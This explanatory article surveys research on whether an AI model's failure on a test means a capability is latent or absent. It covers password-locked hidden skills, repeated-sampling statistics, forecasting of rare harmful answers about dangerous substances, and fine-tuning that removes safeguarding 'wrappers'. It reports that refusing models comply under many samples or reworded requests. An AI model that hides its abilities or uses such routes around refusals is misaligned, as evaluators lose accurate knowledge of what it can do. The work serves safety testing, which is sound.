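# Latent and absent AI capabilities, and which sudden successes can be detected in advance

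## What "latent" and "absent" mean for an AI model's capabilities

A latent capability of an AI model is an ability that the model already has in some form but does not show in an ordinary test. An absent capability is one that the model would still have to acquire. Developers of large language models rely on tests for dangerous abilities when they decide what to release, but a model can fail such a test in either case, and the two cases call for different precautions. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) note in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with little data and computing power, whereas an absent one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) refer in *The Elicitation Game* to numerous cases in which people drew latent capabilities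 out of models, sometimes long after release.

Suppose two models both score zero on the same problems. One solves most of them after training on a single worked example, while the other needs much more training to do as well. *Bits That Count*, a paper on what training adds to a model, found both patterns. When a model already had the skill, a few bits of information, in many cases from one example, unlocked a large part of its best performance. When the skill was missing, reaching a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid skills in models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. On tasks that call for long answers, such as writing code, training on one good demonstration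 was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance without the password.

### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers adjust the parameters until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples, usually with far gentler adjustments. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes an answer more likely if an automatic checker accepts it. Here, "base model" means the model before the change under study, though some researchers use the term only for a model that has only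 been pretrained.

Software generates an answer by sampling, which means drawing one token after another according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers. The single-attempt success rate, p, is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k answers.

Prompting means choosing the text that the model receives. It changes no parameters, but its effect can be very large. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5, an open language model, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. It solved 9.2% of them when the prompt asked only for the final answer and 64.4% when the prompt encouraged step-by-step reasoning. A harness is software around the model that goes further than a prompt by supplying tools, a memory and a loop in which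 to act. With a harness, the model can, for instance, run its own code and try again.

Whether a capability appears absent also depends on how it is scored. A pass-or-fail score records only whether the final result is right, while a partial-credit score also rewards progress along the way. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem and a model that gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. The model completes all five steps in 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, of its attempts. Grading only the final answer therefore shows almost nothing but failure, while testing each step separately gives a score of 30%.

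### Three places to draw the line

Balasubramanian and colleagues define a capability as a measurable behaviour whose average score over many questions and prompts stays clearly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. They call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering means adding a vector to the model's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it processes a text. To find such a vector, they ran a model with and without a step-by-step prompt, took the average difference in activations, and mapped that difference into another model. A vector from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 raised the 7-billion version's score on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, from 8.0% to 20.1% without further training. The same procedure raised the smallest Gemma 2 model's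 score only from 6.2% to 6.4%. They conclude that steering, like prompting, cannot add a capability that is absent.

This line has two problems. First, it puts both of the models that scored zero on the same side, because each needed some training, even though a single example was enough for one of them. The training needed can be very slight. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning. Second, steering can bring in information from outside the model. Balasubramanian and colleagues also derived a vector by contrasting a small pretrained model with its fine-tuned version. Applying it to a larger pretrained model raised that model's score on one mathematics benchmark from 61.1% to 71.3%, above the 67.8% scored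 by the larger model's own fine-tuned version. The larger model had not been fine-tuned, but the vector came from fine-tuning the smaller one. Balasubramanian and colleagues call their definitions "functionally incomplete" and would prefer a criterion based on how well an ability can be isolated inside the model.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, say that a model possesses a capability if, for every input in a stated domain, there is some layer from which a linear readout, in essence a weighted sum of the activations, gives the correct output. A model can meet this definition and still give a wrong final answer. This suits their subject, because they found that fine-tuning tends to hide a skill and seldom removes it. The definition is restricted to a domain because a capability may hold only for some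 inputs. An 8-bit adder circuit, for example, can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits; beyond that it overflows and returns a well-formed but wrong answer. Jain and colleagues present the definition as an idealisation that fits the small artificial tasks they studied, and they do not expect every ability of a large pretrained model to meet it exactly.

Greenblatt and colleagues offer a behavioural account that they call informal. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and it possesses the capability if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. For translating French words, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. They point out that absence is hard to show, because there may be a better prompt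 that nobody has found. They also note that the account leaves out abilities that easy fine-tuning would bring out, which matter a good deal once outsiders can download the weights.

These accounts can disagree about the same model. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to judge from a model's activations whether a proposed answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. A criterion close to that of Jain and colleagues would count the fact as present in the model, while any test of what the model writes would count it as missing. The 9% calls for a little caution because the researchers had to add the true answer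 to the list themselves. The probe shows that the model's activations distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones, which is less than being able to produce it.

### Why the definition needs a budget

A behavioural definition is the natural one for safety tests, because harm comes from what a model does. Without a limit on effort, however, it collapses. The last step of a language model's computation, the softmax function, gives every token a probability above zero. It follows, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, explain, that every finite text permitted by the generation rules has some probability too, including every correct solution. With unlimited samples nothing would count as absent. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add that with an astronomical number of attempts even drawing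 tokens uniformly at random would hit on the right reasoning. For an answer of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 that would take around 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts. (Some sampling methods cut off the least likely tokens, which does set some probabilities to zero, but then the verdict depends on where the user puts the cut-off.)

A claim that a capability is latent or absent has to specify the number of samples. Wu and colleagues compared a small base model with a version of it after reinforcement learning on a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles. With one attempt per puzzle, the base model solved 12% and the trained version 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved all of them. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if its success rate is below about 0.023, roughly the highest rate still plausible after 128 failures in a row. They treat it as feasible from 0.125 upwards, where eight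 attempts yield one success on average. In their five-step problem, the model succeeds at each step with probability 0.3, so its overall success rate is 0.0024, well below the lower threshold. If reinforcement learning raises each step to 0.7, the whole chain succeeds about 17% of the time, and they call this a genuinely new capability. But 1,000 attempts at the original rate would have a 91% chance of at least one success, so an evaluator who drew that many samples would probably have called the ability latent before training. Part of the disagreement over whether reinforcement learning creates abilities is therefore about how many samples to allow.

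Evaluators can use training information and tools as well as samples. From here on, a capability is latent in a model relative to a stated budget of samples, bits of training information, and tools if someone can get the model to show it within that budget. If nobody can, the capability is absent relative to that budget. The same capability in the same model can therefore be absent relative to one budget and latent relative to another.

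Donoway and colleagues measure training information in bits, using excess description length. This is the model's total loss on the training answers, meaning how badly it predicts each one just before learning from it, minus the total loss the finished model would have on the same number of fresh examples. A model that starts at chance on yes-or-no questions has a loss of one bit per answer. If after four examples it gets all the others right with near certainty, it has taken in about four bits, however many examples follow.

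The budget should include tools because, according to Greenblatt and colleagues, fine-tuning does not help estimate what a model would gain from tool access or from the software around an agent. It should also include the information in the prompt. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical paper, distinguishes between giving a system a complete rule, giving it examples that follow the rule, and giving it only the chance to investigate. A system may succeed in one of these conditions and fail in another, even when an ideal observer could extract the same information from each.

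A failed test does not prove that a capability is absent, because the definition covers every way of spending the budget and a tester tries only a few. In *The Elicitation Game*, which tested models with password-hidden skills, fine-tuning worked best, prompting with a few examples did reasonably well, and steering was not effective. Someone who had tried only steering on those models would have wrongly reported many skills as absent, even though Balasubramanian and colleagues had success with steering elsewhere.

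### Six routes from failure to success

A model that fails a task today can come to succeed at it, apparently all at once, in at least six ways.

1. In repeated sampling, a user draws so many answers that a rare correct one turns up.
2. In short fine-tuning, a handful of examples brings out a skill that the model was not using.
3. In reinforcement learning, training rewards the occasional correct answer until it becomes the usual one.
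4. In composition, a model that can already manage each step of a task becomes able to put the steps together.
5. With tools and harnesses, software around the model supplies what its weights lack, such as a calculator, a search engine or a way to test its own work.
6. In further pretraining, a skill appears after a long stretch with no visible progress, though researchers dispute how much of that abruptness comes from the way they score it.

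A capability that repeated sampling brings out is latent, provided the budget covers the number of samples. Further pretraining usually exceeds any budget an evaluator would set, so a capability that requires it usually counts as absent. For the other routes, whether a capability counts as latent or absent depends on the size of the budget.

### Existence, cost and timing

Whether a jump could have been detected in advance involves three questions. Does the model contain any signal of the later success before the change? Can an evaluator find that signal with a feasible amount of effort? Can the evaluator use it to predict when the jump will come? People often conflate these questions, but a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

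Gekhman and colleagues found a signal, but they needed access to the model's activations, about 2,000 labelled questions to train the probe, and the correct answers themselves. An evaluator looking for an unknown exploit doesn't have the correct answer. Exposing the hidden skill of a password-locked model often takes little effort, since a few good demonstrations may be enough, but the jump happens when somebody types the password or supplies the demonstrations, and testing the model can't predict when that will be. The five-step problem comes closest to a yes on all three questions. A few dozen attempts at each separate step would show a success rate near 30%, and multiplying the step rates gives an expected success rate for the whole chain of about 3% once each step reaches 50%, and 17% at 70%. This predicts the step accuracy at which the jump will come. Predicting the date would also require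 knowing how fast training will raise that accuracy, which a single measurement of the base model doesn't show.

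## Success that is already possible but rare: repeated sampling

Repeated sampling is the simplest of the six routes and leaves the model unchanged. A user who asks the same question many times and keeps any correct answer can almost always get a solution to a task that the model fails on almost every attempt. Because nothing in the model changes, success must already have had some probability when the model was tested. The difficulty for a tester is to detect or estimate this small probability with far fewer attempts than users will eventually make.

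### One task, many attempts

Suppose that a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p = 0.001, a tester who stops at 100 attempts will miss the ability about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). With 1,000 attempts, the chance of missing it drops to about 37%. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success takes about 3,000 attempts, or about 3/p in general.

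The formula holds only if p stays fixed and every attempt starts from scratch. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this excludes methods in which later attempts build on earlier ones, such as repairing a program after reading its error messages. The software must also choose tokens at random, because greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives the same answer every time.

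A model that refuses a request in its greedy answer can still comply in some random samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests in its greedy answers. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and one answer wrongly judged harmful among the 10,000 is enough to count a request as answered, so the true shares may be somewhat lower.

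### What zero successes prove

A run of failures puts an upper limit on p, the model's success rate per attempt. By convention, the limit is the value of p at which the run would have a 5% chance of happening. For 128 failures, the limit solves (1 − p)^128 = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/128), or about 0.023. At 95% confidence, then, 128 failures rule out only success rates above 2.3%. Wang and colleagues derive their threshold for a problem beyond a model's reach this way. A model with a 1% success rate would fail 128 times in a row 28% of the time, yet it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts.

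When every attempt fails, the upper limit on the success rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. Gekhman and colleagues recorded 1,000 failed attempts per question, which rules out rates above 0.3%. A user who made 100,000 attempts might still get the answer.

The limit applies to one task at a time. If a tester makes 128 attempts at each of 100 tasks, and the model's true success rate on each is 2.3%, about five tasks will show no successes by chance. If a task consists of several milestones, failures at an early one leave the later ones untested.

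Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports an example from October 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. After 32 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5, the share of problems solved at least once was levelling off, and extrapolation suggested that another 32 runs would add only half a percentage point. Epoch AI then drew ten of the unsolved problems at random and made 100 more attempts at each, all of which failed. The first 32 failures on each problem shouldn't count towards an estimate of GPT-5's success rate, because the problems were chosen for those failures. The 1,000 new failures limit its average rate on the ten problems to about 0.3%, though its rate on any one of them could still be as high as 3%.

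The limit is also specific to one model. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that a successor, GPT-5.4, had a pass@10 of 38% over ten more runs on the benchmark's hardest tier. In one of those runs, it solved a problem that no model had solved before.

### Why the average over many tasks follows a power law

Testers usually report pass@k as an average over a benchmark. For each task the chance of still having no success shrinks by the same factor with every further attempt, which is exponential decay. One might expect the average to behave in the same way, but it often doesn't. In 2024 Brown, Juravsky and colleagues found for mathematics problems, and Hughes, Price and colleagues for attempts to break models' safeguards, that

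−log(average pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the benchmark. When the average is close to 1, the left-hand side is roughly the share of tasks still unsolved. Under this power law it takes ten times as many attempts, over and over, to cut the unsolved share by the same factor.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed both teams' data, which covered 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful prompts, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Each individual problem and prompt followed the exponential, and the power law came from averaging over tasks with different success rates. After k attempts, the tasks still unsolved are mostly those with p below about 1/k, so the unsolved share depends on how many tasks have success rates that small. For example, if p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of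 (1 − p)^k is exactly 1/(k + 1), so 10% of tasks remain unsolved after 9 attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999.

Their general result is that a power law with exponent b appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of tasks near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1). When b is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero, so the benchmark has many very hard tasks. The explanation also accounts for an exception, in which the average success rate of attempts to break Llama 3 8B's safeguards rose faster than any power law. Every prompt had worked within the number of attempts made, so there was no tail of prompts that almost never worked to slow the rise.

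### Extrapolating from a few attempts per task

Testers can use the mixture to forecast the average pass@k for a k too large to test. They make a modest number of attempts at each task, estimate how the success rates are distributed, and calculate the average from that distribution. This is difficult because tasks with a rate between zero and about 1/N usually show no success in N attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues know how many tasks are in that range, though not the rate of each, so they choose the distribution that puts the same share of tasks there. On artificial data with a known exponent, their relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a straight line to the average on logarithmic axes. The straight-line method would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much computing to match that accuracy.

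Kazdan and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Schaeffer's, later criticized both methods. The points used to fit the straight line all come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and the line often predicts impossible pass rates above 100%. Schaeffer's version tended to forecast too low at large k. Their replacement fits a distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts. It gives each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties by fewest attempts. They tested it on sets of 100 to 200 problems with 10,000 recorded attempts at each. Using roughly one to 100 attempts per problem, it forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000 more accurately than the older methods.

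Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) reach almost the same rule by a different argument in *More Bang for the Buck*. If b is below 1, which they describe as the common case for language models, the average number of attempts needed to solve a randomly chosen task is infinite, so a tester who must solve each task before starting the next will eventually get stuck. They prove that making one attempt at each unsolved task in turn, and dropping tasks once solved, finds more distinct solutions for any budget than any other plan based on independent attempts. Kazdan's rule would proceed in the same order until every task has had a success. A tester can therefore use the same attempts to find rare successes and to measure how rare the remaining ones are.

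Such a forecast gives the share of tasks that more attempts would solve but doesn't identify them, which is a problem if one dangerous task matters more than all the rest. It also assumes that no ability is entirely missing, because the distribution that Kazdan and colleagues fit gives every task a success rate above zero. The forecast therefore approaches 100% as k grows. If the model had practically no chance at half the tasks in a benchmark, its success curve would level off instead, as GPT-5's seemed to do. Nobody can tell from a few dozen failures whether an ability has a success rate of 10⁻⁴, which makes it latent on any generous budget, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which makes it absent on every real one. Kazdan and colleagues could measure rates only down to about 10⁻⁴, so their forecasts below that are unchecked.

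### Forecasting the worst query in a deployment

A released model receives a very large number of different queries, rather than one query k times, and some of them are much better than others at drawing out a given behaviour. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a four-step method that uses a much smaller number of test queries to estimate how bad the worst of n deployment queries will be.

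1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. A query that seems harmless in a single trial may have a p of one in a million, and the method uses that number.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A p of 10⁻⁶ becomes −2.63, 10⁻⁴ becomes −2.22 and 0.5 becomes 0.37. The score can take any value from minus to plus infinity, so extending a line of scores never leads to a probability above 1.
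3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b. The reason for expecting a line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and for the one called Gumbel this relationship is linear.
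4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point, Q = −(log n + b)/a, is the one that a single query in n should reach. Converting it back, p = exp(−exp(−Q)), gives the forecast.

As an invented example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in a thousand reaches 10⁻⁴. If the extrapolation follows a straight line in ψ, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, here two thirds. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 1.7%, even though the tester would probably have seen no instance of the behaviour.

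For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each, all meant to extract instructions for making it. They tested four of Anthropic's models, two finished models and the two base models they were built from. Each forecast used 100, 500 or 1,000 test queries to predict the outcome for 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. To save compute, they mostly took p to be the probability of one fixed harmful answer, which can be computed in a single pass without sampling. Their baseline forecasts came from fitting a normal distribution to the scores of all the test queries.

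They forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n deployment queries. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold; for this quantity, they used the probability of a key word in the answer. Log error is the average difference between forecast and outcome, in powers of ten.

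| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, log error | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst-query risk, share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Aggregate risk from 1,000 test queries, log error | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency from 1,000 test queries, log error | 0.76 | 4.04 |

A log error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50, and 2.4 to a factor of about 250. Still, 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk came within one order of magnitude. If the 1.7 and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually close but occasionally very wrong. It overestimates risk more often than it underestimates it, which is the safer error because a forecast that is too low gives a developer false comfort. The baseline underestimated the risk in almost three quarters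 of cases, presumably because it describes the typical query and the danger comes from unusual ones.

In a smaller experiment they estimated p by sampling 100 or 500 answers to each query and counting those with useful instructions. The log error for worst-query risk was only 0.17, though the error can be larger for a probability of 10⁻²⁰ than for one large enough to show up in a few hundred samples. The method also correctly forecast three times out of four whether the highest p would pass 0.5.

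In this setting, testers can get some idea of when the jump will come, because it depends on query volume and developers know how much traffic they have. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during a deployment and using it to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. Their tests covered volume increases of up to three orders of magnitude. Going from thousands of test queries to billions of real ones is an increase of about six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked the forecasts over that range. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proposes fine-tuning agents so that a forecast from a small set of tasks matches their worst results in a larger simulated deployment.

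### Where forecasts from a small sample fail

The probability of one particular written solution is only a lower limit on the chance of any correct solution, and sometimes a very low one. If a solution is 200 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole text is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. The model might still solve the task in half of its attempts by wording the solution differently. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which uses a fixed answer, doesn't count a sentence with the same content in a different order. For an unknown exploit, there is no written solution whose probability could be measured.

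Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which does not require a fixed answer. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, so that these become common, and sample from the copy. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The average weight, counting harmless answers as zero, estimates how often the original would produce a harmful answer. On their benchmarks this matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate individual probabilities directly, which could be used in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues.

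Importance sampling needs a copy of the model that succeeds more often than the original. Steering supplied one here because the models could write the harmful answers but had learned to refuse. If a model succeeds once in a million attempts because it is bad at the task, there may be no steering vector that makes it succeed more often. After a jump, evaluators could in principle use the improved model as the copy and estimate how rare success had been before, but that would be too late to warn anyone.

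Test queries also differ from deployment queries. Jones and colleagues draw both from the same source and leave changes between them to later work, but real users adapt to what a model does. Rewording a request can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, with no attempt at trickery, and the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, the most effective rewording raised it from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³. A tester would almost certainly never see a harmful answer to the original wording, but 2,000 attempts at the reworded version would produce at least one with 95% probability. Forecasts from 30% of these rewordings matched the risk in the other 70%, but the split was random, so both parts contained versions of the same requests. The match therefore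 doesn't show that a forecast would hold for a new kind of request.

Even without any such change, a small sample can miss the rare queries that matter most. Suppose one query in 20,000 uses a trick that works half the time. A test set of 1,000 queries will contain no example of it 95% of the time, while a deployment of 90,000 queries will contain at least one 99% of the time. If the test set misses the trick, a line through its ten highest scores describes only the ordinary queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation set may not reach the extreme tail, and that using ten points makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happened to be in the set. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method of simulating a deployment, which estimates how often behaviours occur under realistic prompts, also loses resolution when events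 are rare enough.

### When nobody can pick out the right answer

A high pass@k is useful only to somebody who can recognise the correct answer among the k. Programs that come with tests are easy to check, as are exploits, which either give access to the target system or don't. The only way to check a research idea or a medical opinion may be to do the work again. An imperfect checker can still let through more wrong answers than right ones. If p is 0.001 and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, 1,000 attempts will yield about one right answer and ten wrong ones that also pass the check. When a capability is called latent because repeated sampling can produce it, the stated budget should therefore specify what checker is available.

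Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, asked how much a base model can do without a checker or further training. They proposed raising the probability of every complete answer to a power, α, and sampling from the resulting distribution. With α = 4, the value they used, an answer that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. Lowering the temperature, a standard setting, also makes sampling favour likely tokens, but it works one token at a time and ignores where each token leads. Suppose that one complete answer has a probability of 0.4, and that three others, which share a different first word, have 0.2 each. With α = 2, low-temperature sampling gives the two openings weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.6² = 0.36, so it favours the second. Power sampling gives them weights of 0.4² = 0.16 and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, so it favours the first, which leads to the most probable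 answer.

Computing these probabilities exactly would mean going through every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to how probable it is under the model compared with the old one. After ten rounds it moves on to the next block. The user receives a single answer, but the process generates about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

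They compared this with reinforcement learning on MATH problems, testing both on three benchmarks: MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA (advanced multiple-choice science questions). The scores below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, with one final answer per question.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
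| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and science and beat it on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not trained on. Low temperature alone gave most of the gain, including 19 of the 25 points on MATH500. Power sampling's largest lead over reinforcement learning was on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where it scored 73.2% against 13.4%. But reinforcement learning had lowered that model's score from 21.3%, so the comparison overstates power sampling's advantage.

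For testers, this means that a base model can score far lower under default settings than with a better way of drawing answers, and that a benchmark gain after reinforcement learning need not mean a new ability. Later work has narrowed the claim. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran the sampler on three newer base models. On MATH-500, the problem set used in the original work, it gained 2.35 to 3.5 points over sampling at a fairly low temperature. On the harder problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it gave no consistent gain, and the models trained with reinforcement learning stayed about 5 to 14 points ahead. Long answers were also a problem on AIME, where the share that ended without a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The settings may partly explain these weaker results. Zhang and colleagues kept 16 blocks per answer but allowed answers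 of up to 8,192 tokens, which would make each block more than twice as long as in the original, and Karan and Du had warned that longer blocks need more rounds of rewriting.

Researchers also disagree about why power sampling works. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a faster version that matched or beat the original. With one model, for example, it scored 75.6% on HumanEval, against 62.2% for the original. The paper also found that keeping the most probable of 32 complete answers did less well. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) examined related samplers that develop many partial answers in parallel. A simple procedure that periodically kept the most probable partial answers recreated most of their gains, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from preferring probable text rather than from sampling accurately from the power distribution.

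On either account, the method helps with answers that the model already finds fairly probable. Karan and Du reported that on MATH500, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their sampler with a single attempt, but fewer with more than one. That model's advantage over the base model tends to fade as k grows, and at large k their sampler matched the base model too. In Zhang and colleagues' test, eight attempts with power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems, against 408 with ordinary sampling. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling missed, and missed ten that ordinary sampling solved. It can even make rare answers harder to find. If a wrong text is ten times as probable as the best correct one, raising both probabilities to the fourth power makes it 10,000 times as probable. Ordinary sampling with a checker is better for finding an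 ability that appears once in a thousand attempts.

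## Short fine-tuning: bringing out a skill or teaching a new one

Repeated sampling can reveal only what a model already does with some probability. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, so if the model succeeds afterwards, the examples may have brought out a skill it already had or taught it a new one. Scores from before and after the training cannot distinguish these cases, because both can produce the same scores.

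Researchers have therefore looked at how much information a model takes in before it succeeds. A few bits can indicate which of several existing skills a task calls for, but they can't specify a method such as long multiplication. If a model multiplies correctly after taking in only a few bits, most of the method was probably already in the model.

### Counting the bits

If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1/2, its loss on that answer is 1 bit; at 1/4 the loss is 2 bits, and at 1/1,024 it is 10 bits. Donoway and colleagues explain why these losses measure information, using an example in which Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and agree on a training procedure. Both have the questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob each answer in a code based on the model's current predictions, so an expected answer takes few bits and a surprising one takes many.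 Both then train their copies on that answer, which keeps the copies identical. At the end, Bob has the trained model, and the number of bits Alice has sent equals the sum of the losses.

Some of those bits are of no general use, because even a well-trained model cannot predict every detail of an answer. Excess description length (EDL), the measure of training information introduced earlier, leaves them out:

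EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i before the model learns from it, and L is the finished model's average loss on fresh examples.

In an invented example, Model A has losses of 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bits on its four training examples, and a final loss of 0.2. Its losses exceed the final loss by 1.8, 0.1, 0 and 0 bits, so its EDL is the sum, 1.9 bits. Model B's loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.2 bits over 1,000 examples. It averages 0.9 bits above the final value, so Model B's EDL is about 900 bits. Both models' losses start at 2.0 and finish at 0.2, but Model B takes in nearly 500 times as much information.

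A single example can carry many bits of information. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them answers "yes" to a certain question. If the answer turns out to be "yes", the learner's loss is 10 bits, and it now knows which rule is right. Donoway and colleagues use this to explain why slight fine-tuning can have such large effects. A pretrained model may already have several ways of responding to a question, and one example can show which of them the user wants. Donoway and colleagues put the most that one example can add to EDL at the length of the answer, which would be one bit for yes or no. That limit holds on average, but the loss is higher for an answer that the learner thought very unlikely.

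The two cases also differ in how EDL grows with training set size. For the invented models, assume that each size is a separate training run and that the loss stays at 0.2 after reaching that value.

| Training examples | Model A, EDL per example | Model B, EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 100 | 0.019 bits | 0.09 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.0019 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 10,000 | 0.00019 bits | 0.09 bits |

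Model A has learned almost everything it will learn after two examples, so further examples only lower its average EDL per example. Model B's average rises until the skill is complete and then falls. Donoway and colleagues predict the same patterns in real models, where EDL per example declines from the start when training elicits a skill and may rise first when training teaches one. They explain the rise with a task made up of many separate parts, all of which the model must see before it can generalise. If there are 100 parts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 519 examples on average to see them all. Until then, the model's loss on new examples stays high, and little of what it has read counts as general information.

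### Early evidence: wrapped and locked skills

Before anyone measured bits in this way, researchers had reason to think that short fine-tuning mostly changes how a model uses the skills it already has. In 2023, Jain and colleagues studied small networks whose skills they knew. They built some with Tracr, which converts a program directly into a network's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one experiment, they took a network that could count how often a certain letter occurred in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so a network could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding the difference. This method would fail on any string where the difference was not the same.

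Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. They found that wrappers often occupy a very small part of the network, and that removing a few weights or neurons restored the original behaviour. When a network seemed to have lost a skill, a few steps of further training on some of the original data brought it back. Language models they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, behaved similarly. A company could therefore fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally remove the wrapper that kept it from using a dangerous skill.

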